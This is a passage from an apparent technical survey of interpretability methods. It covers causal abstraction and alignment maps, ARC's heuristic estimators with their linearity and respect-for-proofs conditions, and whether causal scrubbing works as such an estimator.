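- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. That is, there are invertible maps, one for each layer, under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts, including swaps that use values from earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1.

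The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. A layer can reach only countably many states before any swap at that layer, so the map can give each state a unique real number and write a version of that number into every new coordinate. Since the layer has lost no information, the number determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. The coordinate assigned to S therefore determines S, whether or not the network ever computes S.

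After a swap, S's coordinate has the serial number of one state and the other coordinates have the serial number of another. No input produces this combination without a swap, so the map can translate it back into any unused network state. In the proof, the map translates it into a state from which the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map in effect contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many others like it nearby. Each combination can therefore have its own state, which keeps the map invertible.

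The right-first adding circuit loses information that the left-first hypothesis needs. It holds y + z at L1 and x at L2, so the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 4) both produce the state (8, 1). If we swap in the same value of x + y from a third input, the hypothesis predicts different outputs for the two because their z values differ. The circuit cannot produce both outputs from one state, so even an unrestricted map cannot reach 100%.

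Now suppose the circuit also stores y at L3, where later layers ignore it. The output is still L1 + L2, and the circuit never adds x and y. But we can choose L2 + L3, L1 − L3 and L3 as new coordinates, the first two of which equal x + y and z. On (1, 3, 5), the state (8, 1, 3) becomes (4, 5, 3) in these coordinates. Replacing the 4 with 9, the value of x + y on (4, 5, 6), gives (9, 5, 3), which translates back to L1 = 8, L2 = 6 and L3 = 3. The output is 14, as the left-first hypothesis predicts. The same map works for every pair of inputs, so the false hypothesis has an IIA of 100%.

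That map is linear, so requiring linearity is not enough to make the test reliable. In this circuit, the left-first hypothesis passes if we allow every invertible linear map but fails if we allow only rotations, because rotated coordinates always split the output L1 + L2 into two perpendicular parts, and L2 + L3 and L1 − L3 are not perpendicular.

### What the maps could learn in practice

Theorem 1 shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map. One left the neurons as they were, another was a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and the third was a *reversible residual network*, a nonlinear neural network that can always be run backwards.

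The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on hierarchical equality to more than 99% accuracy. It tested two algorithms, one that checks each pair for equality and then compares the results, and one that has a variable only for the first pair. With rotations as the alignment map, IIA for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network computes these variables early and no longer holds them separately by the end. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion.

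A third algorithm copies the first object into a variable and works out the answer in one more step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps, although Theorem 1 suggests that a perfect map should exist. The researchers checked whether the network had lost information, but found no two of 1.28 million random inputs with the same hidden state. They then trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, and it got more than 99% of those right. On the full training set of 1.28 million swaps, it never got above 55%. The map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof, so the maps that researchers train are more limited than the theorem's.

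The maps could still align an algorithm with a network that had learned nothing. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that checks both pairs. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task.

The map translates the activations into new coordinates, the swap changes some of them, and the inverse map translates them back. Without a swap, the two translations cancel out, so the map cannot affect the network's ordinary answers. But training the map can shape the swapped activations so that the remaining random layers give the right output. IIA counts only the runs with a swap, so the map itself can solve the task, as long as the earlier layers have preserved the input.

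The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

| Model | Solves the task? | IIA with the nonlinear map |
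|---|---|---|
| Trained, 160M and 410M | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Trained, 31M and 70M | No | Lower than before training |
| Randomly initialised, all sizes | No | 100% |
| Trained, 410M, tested on new names | Yes | 100% |
| Randomly initialised, 410M, tested on new names | No | No alignment found |

For the two smallest models, training made the alignment worse. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract. They also repeated the test on five versions of the 410M model with different random starting weights. The main pattern held, but for one trained version they found no good alignment even with the nonlinear map, probably because the map itself was poorly trained.

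The 410M model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. The largest nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA at every stage, even before training began. Smaller nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA only later in training, and the linear map came close only for the fully trained model. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This pattern suggests that linear maps are the better guide to what a model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may partly learn the task too.

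### The dilemma

If we allow only linear maps, we assume that networks store information linearly, and we may reject a true explanation of a network that doesn't. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's size. This creates nested layers that a linear map can't separate. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but these cases are less clear, because a circle or helix can still lie within a linear subspace of several dimensions that a rotation could isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map.

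If we allow any alignment map, we don't have to assume that networks store information linearly, but nearly every algorithm passes the test. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. It is also hard to use causal abstraction to find out how networks store information, because the choice of map already assumes an answer.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful probe can find almost anything in a network's activations, including patterns the probe itself has memorised, while a weak one can miss what is there. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether the network uses the information. Sutter and colleagues argue that the problem has returned in the alignment map, and that the probing literature never solved it. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to expect linear features can restrict themselves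 to linear maps, and others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Replies and proposed restrictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle showing that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" are trivial. Causal requirements don't solve this problem if the maps are unrestricted, though many philosophers expected them to.

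They respond by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. They describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality that checks whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit has no variable for the second pair, but a map can recover that variable by comparing the final answer with the first check. Under that map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. They are willing to accept this because anyone with the map can control the circuit perfectly through the algorithm's variables. But setting the first-pair variable requires replacing one rule in the circuit and rewriting another, and most people would deny that the circuit works the way the algorithm does.

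For Geiger, Harding and Icard, a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map, or after further training. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in dollars falls between two numbers might be given a price in Turkish lira instead. They don't name one correct class of maps, and they expect the right class to vary with the kind of system and task. On this view, a perfect IIA shows that researchers can control a network through an algorithm's variables, but they need separate evidence that the algorithm explains the network.

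The experiment with new names supports requiring the map to generalise, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one when ordinary test data had not. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the equality task also tested on new random vectors and the map for the random network still scored over 80%. The new-names test also used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether a powerful map would generalise just as well for a wrong algorithm on a trained model.

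Another proposal is to keep the states that swaps produce close to those the network normally reaches. Grant and colleagues found that swaps in Boundless DAS often produce states unlike any of these, so they added a penalty for such states when training the map. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought the states closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy on the swaps. In small synthetic tasks, a version that applied only to the causally relevant coordinates also improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They present the penalty as a first step. Keeping states close to normal ones would not by itself block the construction behind Theorem 1, because if a normal state clearly leads to a given output, so do uncountably many states next to it, and the map could use those.

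*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites Sutter and colleagues' result and uses only a linear map, which reads a concept from one subspace of the activations. Because the map is a projection, researchers can measure the size of each edit and spot unusually large ones by comparing them with the changes that interchange interventions normally cause. The method still relies on the concept being stored linearly.

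In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) regard alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. They instead test whether two networks work the same way, which doesn't require naming an algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other network about as much as it resembles its own original.

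They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For the name task, the average score between Pythia and GPT-2 models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

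The method avoids the search for an alignment map between a network and an algorithm, but it measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. Two networks that run the same algorithm on differently curved representations could therefore look different. For language models, researchers also have to know which components belong to the circuit before they can make the variants.

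## What do linearity and respect for proofs require of an estimator?

A heuristic estimator judges an explanation without any swaps. It is a program G that takes an expression Y, which defines a number, and a set of arguments Π, and returns its best guess at the number, written G(Y | Π). For a neural network, Y would be the behaviour, E[f(x)], and the arguments would describe how the network produces it.

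### Twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from arithmetic. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. The obvious guess for each digit, without computing any square roots, is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the guess for the sum of all twenty is 90.

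Now suppose an argument π₁₀₁ proves that the first digit is 5 by showing that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. The estimate should change for that digit and stay the same for the other nineteen.

| Arguments in Π | Calculation | G(Y \| Π) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| Proof for √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| Proofs for √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| Proofs for all twenty | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + … | 78 |

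An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. If we only know that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049879, the digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. Its estimate should then be 6.5, which makes the total 92.

The first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78, because the first digit happened to be above average while most of the others were below it. A valid argument can therefore make an estimate worse, which is why Christiano and colleagues did not require in 2022 that every valid argument improve it. G(Y | Π) is the guess of someone who has done the calculations in Π and no others. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* says that a heuristic estimator "extracts a subjective expectation from a state of knowledge".

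### A proof checker that always gives a number

Heuristic estimators generalise proof checkers. A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof, and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. If the proof fails, the checker does not determine whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator returns a number in every case, even when it is given no arguments. It also has to combine several arguments, because a later argument can overturn an earlier one, whereas one valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

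Neither program searches for arguments itself. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), points out that an estimator may be wrong about a circuit's output on a particular input, even though anyone could find it by running the circuit. The estimator uses that calculation only if Π contains it. This restriction makes an estimator useful for judging explanations, because if G could work out the answer by itself, a good estimate would be no evidence that the argument was good.

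The analogy helps less in deciding what makes an estimator correct. A proof checker should accept only proofs of true statements, but we can't require an estimator to return only true values. If we have no proofs, 90 is a good estimate of Y even though the true value is 78. Researchers have instead proposed conditions on how the estimates should relate to one another.

### The requirements

Christiano and colleagues proposed six conditions in 2022. Three of them do most of the formal work:

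- **Constants.** If c is a number, G(c | Π) = c.
- **Linearity.** For any numbers a and b and any expressions X and Y, G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

The condition on constants covers only numbers that are written out, so by itself it does not require G(2 · 2 | Π) to be 4. Linearity only constrains how the estimate of a sum relates to the estimates of its terms. The network itself can be nonlinear, and X could be the square of an activation or the output of a hundred layers. Respect for proofs depends on the proof system, and the aim is an estimator that respects as many kinds of proof as possible. This condition must hold for every Π, so no further argument, however misleading, can push the estimate below zero.

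The fourth condition is that repeating or reordering the arguments does not change the estimate. The fifth, *independence of irrelevant arguments*, is that an argument with no bearing on X should not change the estimate of X. The sixth, the *presumption of independence*, is that if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) should equal G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π). The last two are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

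The digit example relies on both the formal and the informal conditions. Linearity divides the estimate of Y into twenty estimates, and respect for proofs sets the first to 5 once π₁₀₁ is in Π. But the formal conditions don't require an unproved digit to count as 4.5. An estimator that counted every unproved digit as 0 would also satisfy them, and its estimates would go from 0 to 5 to 9 and end at 78. The formal conditions would also allow the proof about √101 to change the estimate for √102. Only the independence of irrelevant arguments rules this out.

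### Bounds and equalities

Respect for proofs covers only proofs that a quantity is at least zero, but linearity extends it to other bounds. Suppose Π includes a proof that Y is at least 3. Then Y − 3 ≥ 0, so G(Y − 3 | Π) ≥ 0. By linearity and the condition on constants, the left side equals G(Y | Π) − 3, so the estimate of Y must be at least 3. The same reasoning works for upper bounds.

Respect for proofs also applies to equalities. A proof that X = Y gives two inequalities, X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. The first requires G(X | Π) ≥ G(Y | Π) and the second requires the reverse, so the two estimates must be equal. Without the proof they can differ, even if X and Y are the same function written in two ways. A researcher who rewrites part of a network in a more convenient form therefore has to supply a proof that the new form is equivalent.

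Not every proven fact should restrict the estimate in this way. Neyman considers a proof that a probability is either below 1/3 or above 2/3. The probability can't be 1/2, but 1/2 is still a reasonable estimate, because we don't know which of the two is true. An estimate should always satisfy a proven linear inequality, though, because if every possible value satisfies it, so does any average of those values.

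These conditions already rule out some natural ideas. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that takes the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be bits, each either 0 or 1, that are so hard to analyse that we can prove nothing else about them. Consider the four products

AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B).

Each of the four products is 0 or 1, so the midpoint estimator returns 1/2 for each, and the estimates add to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1, whatever A and B are, so their sum is provably 1. The midpoint estimator therefore violates linearity, even though its estimate of any single quantity stays within every proven bound on that quantity.

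### Squares and products

Proofs about squares restrict the estimate of a product. For any numbers a and b, (aX + bY)² is at least zero. If Π contains a proof of this with the square multiplied out, linearity gives

a²G(X²) + 2abG(XY) + b²G(Y²) ≥ 0,

where all the estimates use the same Π. Suppose that G(X²) = 4 and G(Y²) = 1. Taking a = 1 and b = 1 gives 5 + 2G(XY) ≥ 0, and taking b = −1 gives 5 − 2G(XY) ≥ 0, so G(XY) lies between −2.5 and 2.5. Taking b = 2 and b = −2 narrows the range to between −2 and 2.

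No other choice of a and b narrows it further. In general, the most restrictive choice is a = G(Y²) and b = −G(XY). Substituting these and dividing by G(Y²), if it is positive, gives

G(XY)² ≤ G(X²)G(Y²).

If G(Y²) is zero, the original inequality can hold for every a and b only if G(XY) is zero too, so the result still holds. The result is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also holds for ordinary averages. The values of a and b that give the tightest bound depend on the estimates, which may change when we add an argument to Π, so the result is guaranteed only if Π contains the proofs for all a and b. A finite list of proofs generally gives a looser bound.

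### Two bits

These requirements can leave the estimate of a product of bits undetermined. Let A and B be bits with G(A) = G(B) = 1/2, and write t for G(AB). By linearity, the estimates of the four products above are t, 1/2 − t, 1/2 − t and t. If Π contains proofs that all four products are nonnegative, t must lie between 0 and 1/2.

We can't narrow this range further using facts that hold for all bits. Each value of t in the range is the true average of AB over some collection of pairs of bits, and true averages satisfy linearity and agree with every such fact. The table gives three cases. The exclusive or of A and B equals A + B − 2AB, so its estimate is 1 − 2t.

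| G(AB) | Pairs of bits with this average | Estimate for exclusive or | G(AB) − G(A)G(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly one bit is 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| 1/4 | All four pairs equally common | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Both bits are always the same | 0 | 1/4 |

The presumption of independence would give the middle row. Linearity and respect for proofs allow all three rows, so an estimator can satisfy both requirements and still return any value from 0 to 1 for the exclusive or.

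We also can't require G(XY) = G(X)G(Y) for all expressions. A bit A multiplied by itself is the same bit, so if G(A) = 1/2, a proof that A · A = A requires G(A · A) to be 1/2, but the rule would make it 1/4. The product can therefore only be a default that arguments can change.

More generally, the two requirements can't produce the default because they consist entirely of linear equations and inequalities. If two sets of estimates satisfy them, so does the average of the two sets. The product rule doesn't have this property. It holds if both bits are always 0 and if both are always 1, but averaging the estimates from these two cases gives 1/2 for A, B and AB, whereas the product rule requires 1/4 for AB.

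### Subjective covariance

The last column of the table is what Christiano and colleagues call the *subjective covariance* of A and B:

G(XY | Π) − G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

Subjective covariance has the same form as ordinary covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, but it describes a state of knowledge. Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and let Y again be the sum of all twenty digits. Both numbers are fixed, but before we know X, a higher guess for X should go with a higher guess for Y, because X is one of the digits summed in Y. If we treat the digits as unrelated and each value from 0 to 9 as equally likely, the subjective covariance is 8.25. Once Π contains a proof that X = 5, we can also prove that XY = 5Y. The estimate of XY is then 5 times the estimate of Y, so the subjective covariance is zero.

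Mark Xu, who helped develop the approach, explained how the default is meant to be used in an interview with Daniel Filan. The estimator first estimates the product of two quantities by multiplying their estimates. Given an argument that the quantities are correlated, it then adds their covariance. Xu suggested applying the default to every multiplication in a network, and expected the result to be fairly good for a randomly initialised network, where correlations have no consistent direction. The default fails badly for squares, because when the estimate of a quantity is zero, the estimate of its square is zero too, although the true average of the square is positive for anything that varies.

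The default can also conflict with respect for proofs in less obvious ways. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but we have no figure for X and Z. If we presume that X and Z are unrelated and enter 0, the estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

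A square can't have a negative average, so if the other figures are right, the missing covariance between X and Z must be at least 0.6 to bring this estimate up to zero. X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so they can't be unrelated to each other. Christiano and colleagues think the right guess is probably 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which assumes that X and Z are related only through Y.

Replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0 would violate linearity, because the estimates of this square's terms would still add up to −1.2. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method, which tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, and sets those it doesn't track to zero. It met all of their conditions except respect for proofs. They thought an estimator that also respected sum-of-squares proofs would be a major step forward.

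### An estimator that meets both requirements

Neyman shows that a fast program can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, at least for Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit computes one output bit from several input bits, using operations such as AND and OR. The program estimates p(C), the share of all possible inputs on which the circuit C outputs 1.

Write C[x₁ = 0] for the circuit with its first input fixed at 0. Neyman's version of linearity is

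G(C | Π) = ½ G(C[x₁ = 0] | Π) + ½ G(C[x₁ = 1] | Π),

and likewise for every other input bit. If we fix the bits one after another, we find that G(C | Π) must be the average of the estimates for every individual input. Respect for proofs applies to any proven linear inequality between the p-values of several circuits. But a single proof that something holds for every input does not become a single argument that covers them all. Each input needs its own argument.

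The estimator accepts only proofs as arguments and works as follows:

1. Check each argument, and keep the linear constraints that the valid ones prove.
2. Add the constraints that must hold between versions of the same circuit. For example, p(C) is the average of p(C[x₁ = 0]) and p(C[x₁ = 1]).
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, to choose a value for every circuit that the constraints mention.
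4. Find a formula for the circuit's output on each input that agrees with the chosen values. Return the average of the formula over the relevant inputs.

The formula in step 4 has one coefficient for each version of the circuit that appears in the constraints. The estimate for an input is the sum of the coefficients for the versions that allow that input. If several sets of coefficients fit, the estimator uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

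For a small example, let C output x₁ AND x₂, and let Π contain proofs that p(C) = 1/4 and p(C[x₁ = 0]) = 0. These proofs fix both values, so step 2 adds nothing and step 3 has no choice to make. Step 4 needs a coefficient β₀ that counts for every input, and a coefficient β₁ that counts only when x₁ = 0. Half of all inputs have x₁ = 0, so the two proven values require

β₀ + ½β₁ = 1/4 and β₀ + β₁ = 0.

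The solution is β₀ = 1/2 and β₁ = −1/2. If we add a proof that p(C[x₂ = 0]) = 0, the formula gains a third coefficient, β₂, which applies when x₂ = 0. The solution then becomes β₀ = 3/4 and β₁ = β₂ = −1/2.

| x₁, x₂ | True output | Estimate from two proofs | Estimate from three proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

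Both columns of estimates average 1/4, as the first proof requires. With two proofs, the estimator also gives the correct value of 1/2 for C[x₁ = 1], which follows from them by linearity. It gives 1/4 for C[x₂ = 1], whose true value is 1/2, because neither proof is about x₂. The third proof corrects this but also makes the estimate for the input (0, 0) negative. An output bit can't be negative, but the estimate is still consistent with linearity and respect for proofs unless Π contains a proof about that input.

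Step 3 always has a solution, because the true p-values satisfy all the constraints. The step depends only on Π, so it chooses the same values for every circuit. The estimator respects proofs because these values obey every proven constraint. It is linear because it uses one formula for all versions of a circuit. Averaging that formula over all inputs gives the same result as averaging it over the inputs with x₁ = 0, then over those with x₁ = 1, and averaging the two results. Neyman also proves that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the circuit and arguments.

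With better arguments, this estimator can give useful estimates for circuits that are hard to analyse. Neyman applies it to formulas made of k clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value, and the formula is true if every clause holds. If we choose the required values at random, a clause holds with probability 7/8, so the average formula is true for (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs. Further proofs can give the average over all formulas that agree with the given formula about a single variable. Given these proofs, the estimator starts at (7/8)ᵏ and adds the difference that each variable makes. Neyman tested the estimates on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. They explained 78% of the variation in the formulas' true values.

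Even so, the estimator has no presumption of independence. Suppose we prove that two circuits each output 1 on half of their inputs, and want an estimate for a third circuit that computes the AND of their outputs. If no proof involves the third circuit, its formula has no coefficients and the estimate is 0. If we add proofs that its value lies between 0 and 1/2, step 3 can return any number in that range, and the method has no rule that favours 1/4, the value independence would give.

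## Is causal scrubbing itself a heuristic estimator?

Neyman's estimator for Boolean circuits is linear and respects proofs, but it has no presumption of independence. Causal scrubbing also satisfies a form of linearity, but it doesn't respect proofs, and it presumes independence in that it treats activations as unrelated unless the hypothesis connects them.

We can treat causal scrubbing as a heuristic estimator by taking the hypothesis h as the argument and the scrubbed expectation as the estimate. Y is then the behaviour E[f(x)], and G(Y | h) is the average of f after all the swaps that h permits. The 2022 definition by Christiano and colleagues is broad enough to include this and even plain random sampling, so we need to ask which of their conditions scrubbing meets. Redwood Research never promised that it would meet them all. In the early draft, Chan and colleagues describe it as a way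 to evaluate "particular considerations", not as a fully valid method for explaining a network.

### What scrubbing presumes

When no hypothesis relates the network's outputs to its inputs, scrubbing's natural default guess is the loss after shuffling the labels. Suppose the loss is (o − y)², where o is the output and y is the label. Shuffling gives an average of

E[o²] − 2E[o]E[y] + E[y²].

The true average has E[oy] in the middle term. Shuffling replaces this average of a product with the product of the averages, which is the presumption of independence.

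A hypothesis that names features corrects this default. Let a node multiply two activations, U and V, and let the hypothesis name a feature for each. Scrubbing draws a reference input x, then one input that matches x on U's feature and another that matches x on V's feature. Write u(x) for the average of U over the inputs that match x on its feature, and v(x) for the same average of V. The two draws are independent once x is fixed, so the scrubbed average of the product is E[uv], or

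E[U]E[V] + Cov(u, v).

This is the default guess plus the part of the covariance that the named features account for. For example, suppose the input is a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and U and V both equal that digit. The true average of UV is 28.5.

| Feature named for both U and V | Average digit for each value of the feature | Scrubbed average of UV |
|---|---|---|
| None (a constant) | 4.5 | 20.25 |
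| Whether the digit is odd | 4 or 5 | 20.5 |
| Whether the digit is at least 5 | 2 or 7 | 26.5 |
| The digit itself | 0 to 9 | 28.5 |

By the maximum-entropy theorem, the same holds for the whole graph: activations are unrelated except through the features that the hypothesis names.

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Christiano and colleagues cite Terence Tao's rule of treating events with a known source of correlation as independent once that source is held fixed. Scrubbing automates this rule, with the named features as the source of correlation.

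Causal scrubbing even gives the answer that Christiano and colleagues favour in their example of three quantities, where X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y. If the quantities are jointly Gaussian and a hypothesis names Y as the feature for both X and Z, the average of X given Y is 0.9Y, and so is the average of Z given Y. The scrubbed average of XZ is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which matches their maximum-entropy guess for the missing covariance between X and Z.

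Maximum entropy is harder to use in ARC's setting, where the estimator may know only a few statistics of a distribution. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable with mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. No distribution with these statistics has the highest entropy, because making an extreme value rarer and larger always brings the entropy closer to a Gaussian's. Scrubbing doesn't have this problem because it draws from a finite set of inputs, and Redwood Research shows that exactly one distribution over them has the highest entropy in that case.

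Scrubbing keeps some correlations that no one has argued for, because unimportant parents of the same node share a random input. To apply the theorem, Redwood merges these parents into one node and gives it the same value on every input. Scrubbing therefore assumes independence between the nodes of a particular graph, and drawing the graph differently changes that assumption.

### Measured parts, presumed connections

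Causal scrubbing gets its numbers by running the network, whereas ARC wants an estimator that works without running it. Christiano and colleagues distinguish *inductive* estimates, which generalise from observed outputs, from *deductive* ones, which work forward from the definition of the object being studied. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, we have strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, but we haven't learned why. We would get the same evidence from a circuit deliberately scrambled to be incomprehensible. Replacing the random inputs with a fixed list of random-looking ones wouldn't explain the behaviour either.

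Causal scrubbing uses induction to learn how each component behaves and deduction to determine how the components fit together. To find how component A responds when z1 is greater than 3, researchers run A on inputs that meet this condition rather than deriving its response from the weights. The hypothesis determines only which of the resulting activations can occur together.

This reverses the usual role of an argument. In the example of the twenty digits, the estimate began as a crude guess of 90, and arguments brought it to 78. In scrubbing, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step permits no harmful swaps, so the estimate is simply the measured average of f. The vaguest hypothesis therefore gives exactly the right estimate, and more specific ones can at best match it. A correct estimate is impressive only if the hypothesis permitted many swaps that could have made it wrong.

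The presumption of independence can still let an estimate extrapolate beyond the dataset. Suppose a network fails only when two neurons fire together, and in a dataset of 1,000 inputs each neuron fires on 10, but the two never fire together. The measured failure rate is 0. If the hypothesis treats the neurons as unrelated, the scrubbed failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. That is wrong for this dataset, but it may be a better guess for the wider population of inputs. It may also be a much worse one if the network has learned to prevent the neurons from firing together.

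### Linearity

The tests of linearity and respect for proofs below are original derivations from Redwood's definitions, not published results.

Suppose the output node computes aX + bY, and the hypothesis names both X and Y. For instance, f might add up the losses on two predicted words. Scrubbing draws an input for X and another for Y. By the argument behind Lemma 1, the input drawn for X is, taken alone, an ordinary sample from the dataset. From that point on, the algorithm treats X exactly as it would if X were the output and this input were the reference. The average value of X is therefore G(X | h), where we use only the part of h that leads into X. The same is true of Y. The two draws may be related, but that doesn't affect the average of a sum, so

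G(aX + bY | h) = aG(X | h) + bG(Y | h).

If the hypothesis leaves X and Y unnamed, they share one random input and the equation still holds, with the true averages on the right.

Linearity appears to hold for sums at the output. ARC's condition is much broader because it covers every pair of expressions. A hypothesis about a network that computes X and Y gives no estimate for XY or X² unless the graph has nodes for them, and whoever adds those nodes has to decide what they mean.

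Scrubbing can also fail Neyman's version of linearity, which requires the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of the estimates with one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. Let A be a random bit, let B be a copy of it, and let the circuit output AB. A hypothesis that gives both nodes a constant meaning leads to an estimate of ½ × ½ = 1/4. If the input bit is fixed at 0, every replacement has A = B = 0, so the estimate is 0. If it is fixed at 1, the estimate is 1. The average is therefore 1/2, not 1/4.

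We can restore the equality by drawing replacements from the full dataset even when the bit is fixed. Both estimates and their average are then 1/4. But with its input fixed at 1, the circuit always outputs 1, and the estimate is still 1/4.

### Respect for proofs

Let A be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let B again be a copy of A. The network outputs 2AB − A². Since B = A, the output is 2A² − A² = A², which is always 1, so proving that it is at least zero takes one line.

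Let the output node have three parents, A, B and A². The scrubbed expectation depends on what the hypothesis names.

| Hypothesis | Inputs drawn for A, B and A² | Scrubbed expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Names none of the three | One shared input | 1 |
| Names all three, each with a constant meaning | Three independent inputs | −1 |
| Names all three, with A's value as the feature at A only | Three independent inputs, in effect | −1 |
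| Names all three, with A's value as the feature at A and B | The inputs for A and B agree on A | 1 |

With constant meanings, A and B come from unrelated inputs, so AB averages 0. A² is 1 on every input, so the estimate of 2AB − A² is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1. Linearity holds here, since this is twice the estimate of AB minus the estimate of A². But the estimate is negative, even though the output provably never is.

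The first two rows differ because, under the sampling rule described by Redwood Research, a node's unnamed parents share an input and its named parents don't. Giving a node a constant meaning changes the estimate from 1 to −1, even though it seems to add nothing to the hypothesis. In effect, it adds the claim that the node's relation to the other parents doesn't matter.

A better hypothesis can fix the problem. If it names A's value as the feature at both A and B, the two activations always match and the estimate returns to 1. An approximate feature may not be enough. If the feature is a balanced guess at A that is right on a share p of inputs, whichever value the guess takes, the estimate is 2(2p − 1)² − 1. This is −0.5 at 75% accuracy and doesn't reach zero until accuracy is about 85%.

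A scrubbed expectation of −1 is also a good result for testing a hypothesis. Redwood can measure the true average, which is 1, and the gap shows that the hypothesis left out something important. The failure matters only if we want to use the scrubbed expectation as a belief about the network.

Some bounds hold under any hypothesis. The output node always applies its real function to the activations it receives, so if its last step is to square a number, the result can't be negative. For example, ARC's method of tracking covariances gave an estimate of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², but scrubbing never gives a negative estimate if one node computes the whole square. If we instead multiply out the square and give each term its own node, a hypothesis that keeps X paired with Y and Y paired with Z, but treats X and Z as unrelated, gives −1.2 again.

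Both graphs give the same output on every input, as Redwood's definition of a hypothesis requires. An estimator that respects proofs would return the same estimate for both once it had a proof that they were equal. Scrubbing uses the equality only to decide whether a graph is allowed.

Causal scrubbing has no general method for adding a proof to an arbitrary existing hypothesis. It takes a single hypothesis as input, so a researcher who has proved that B = A must find the nodes involved and rewrite their features by hand.

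### Joining two hypotheses

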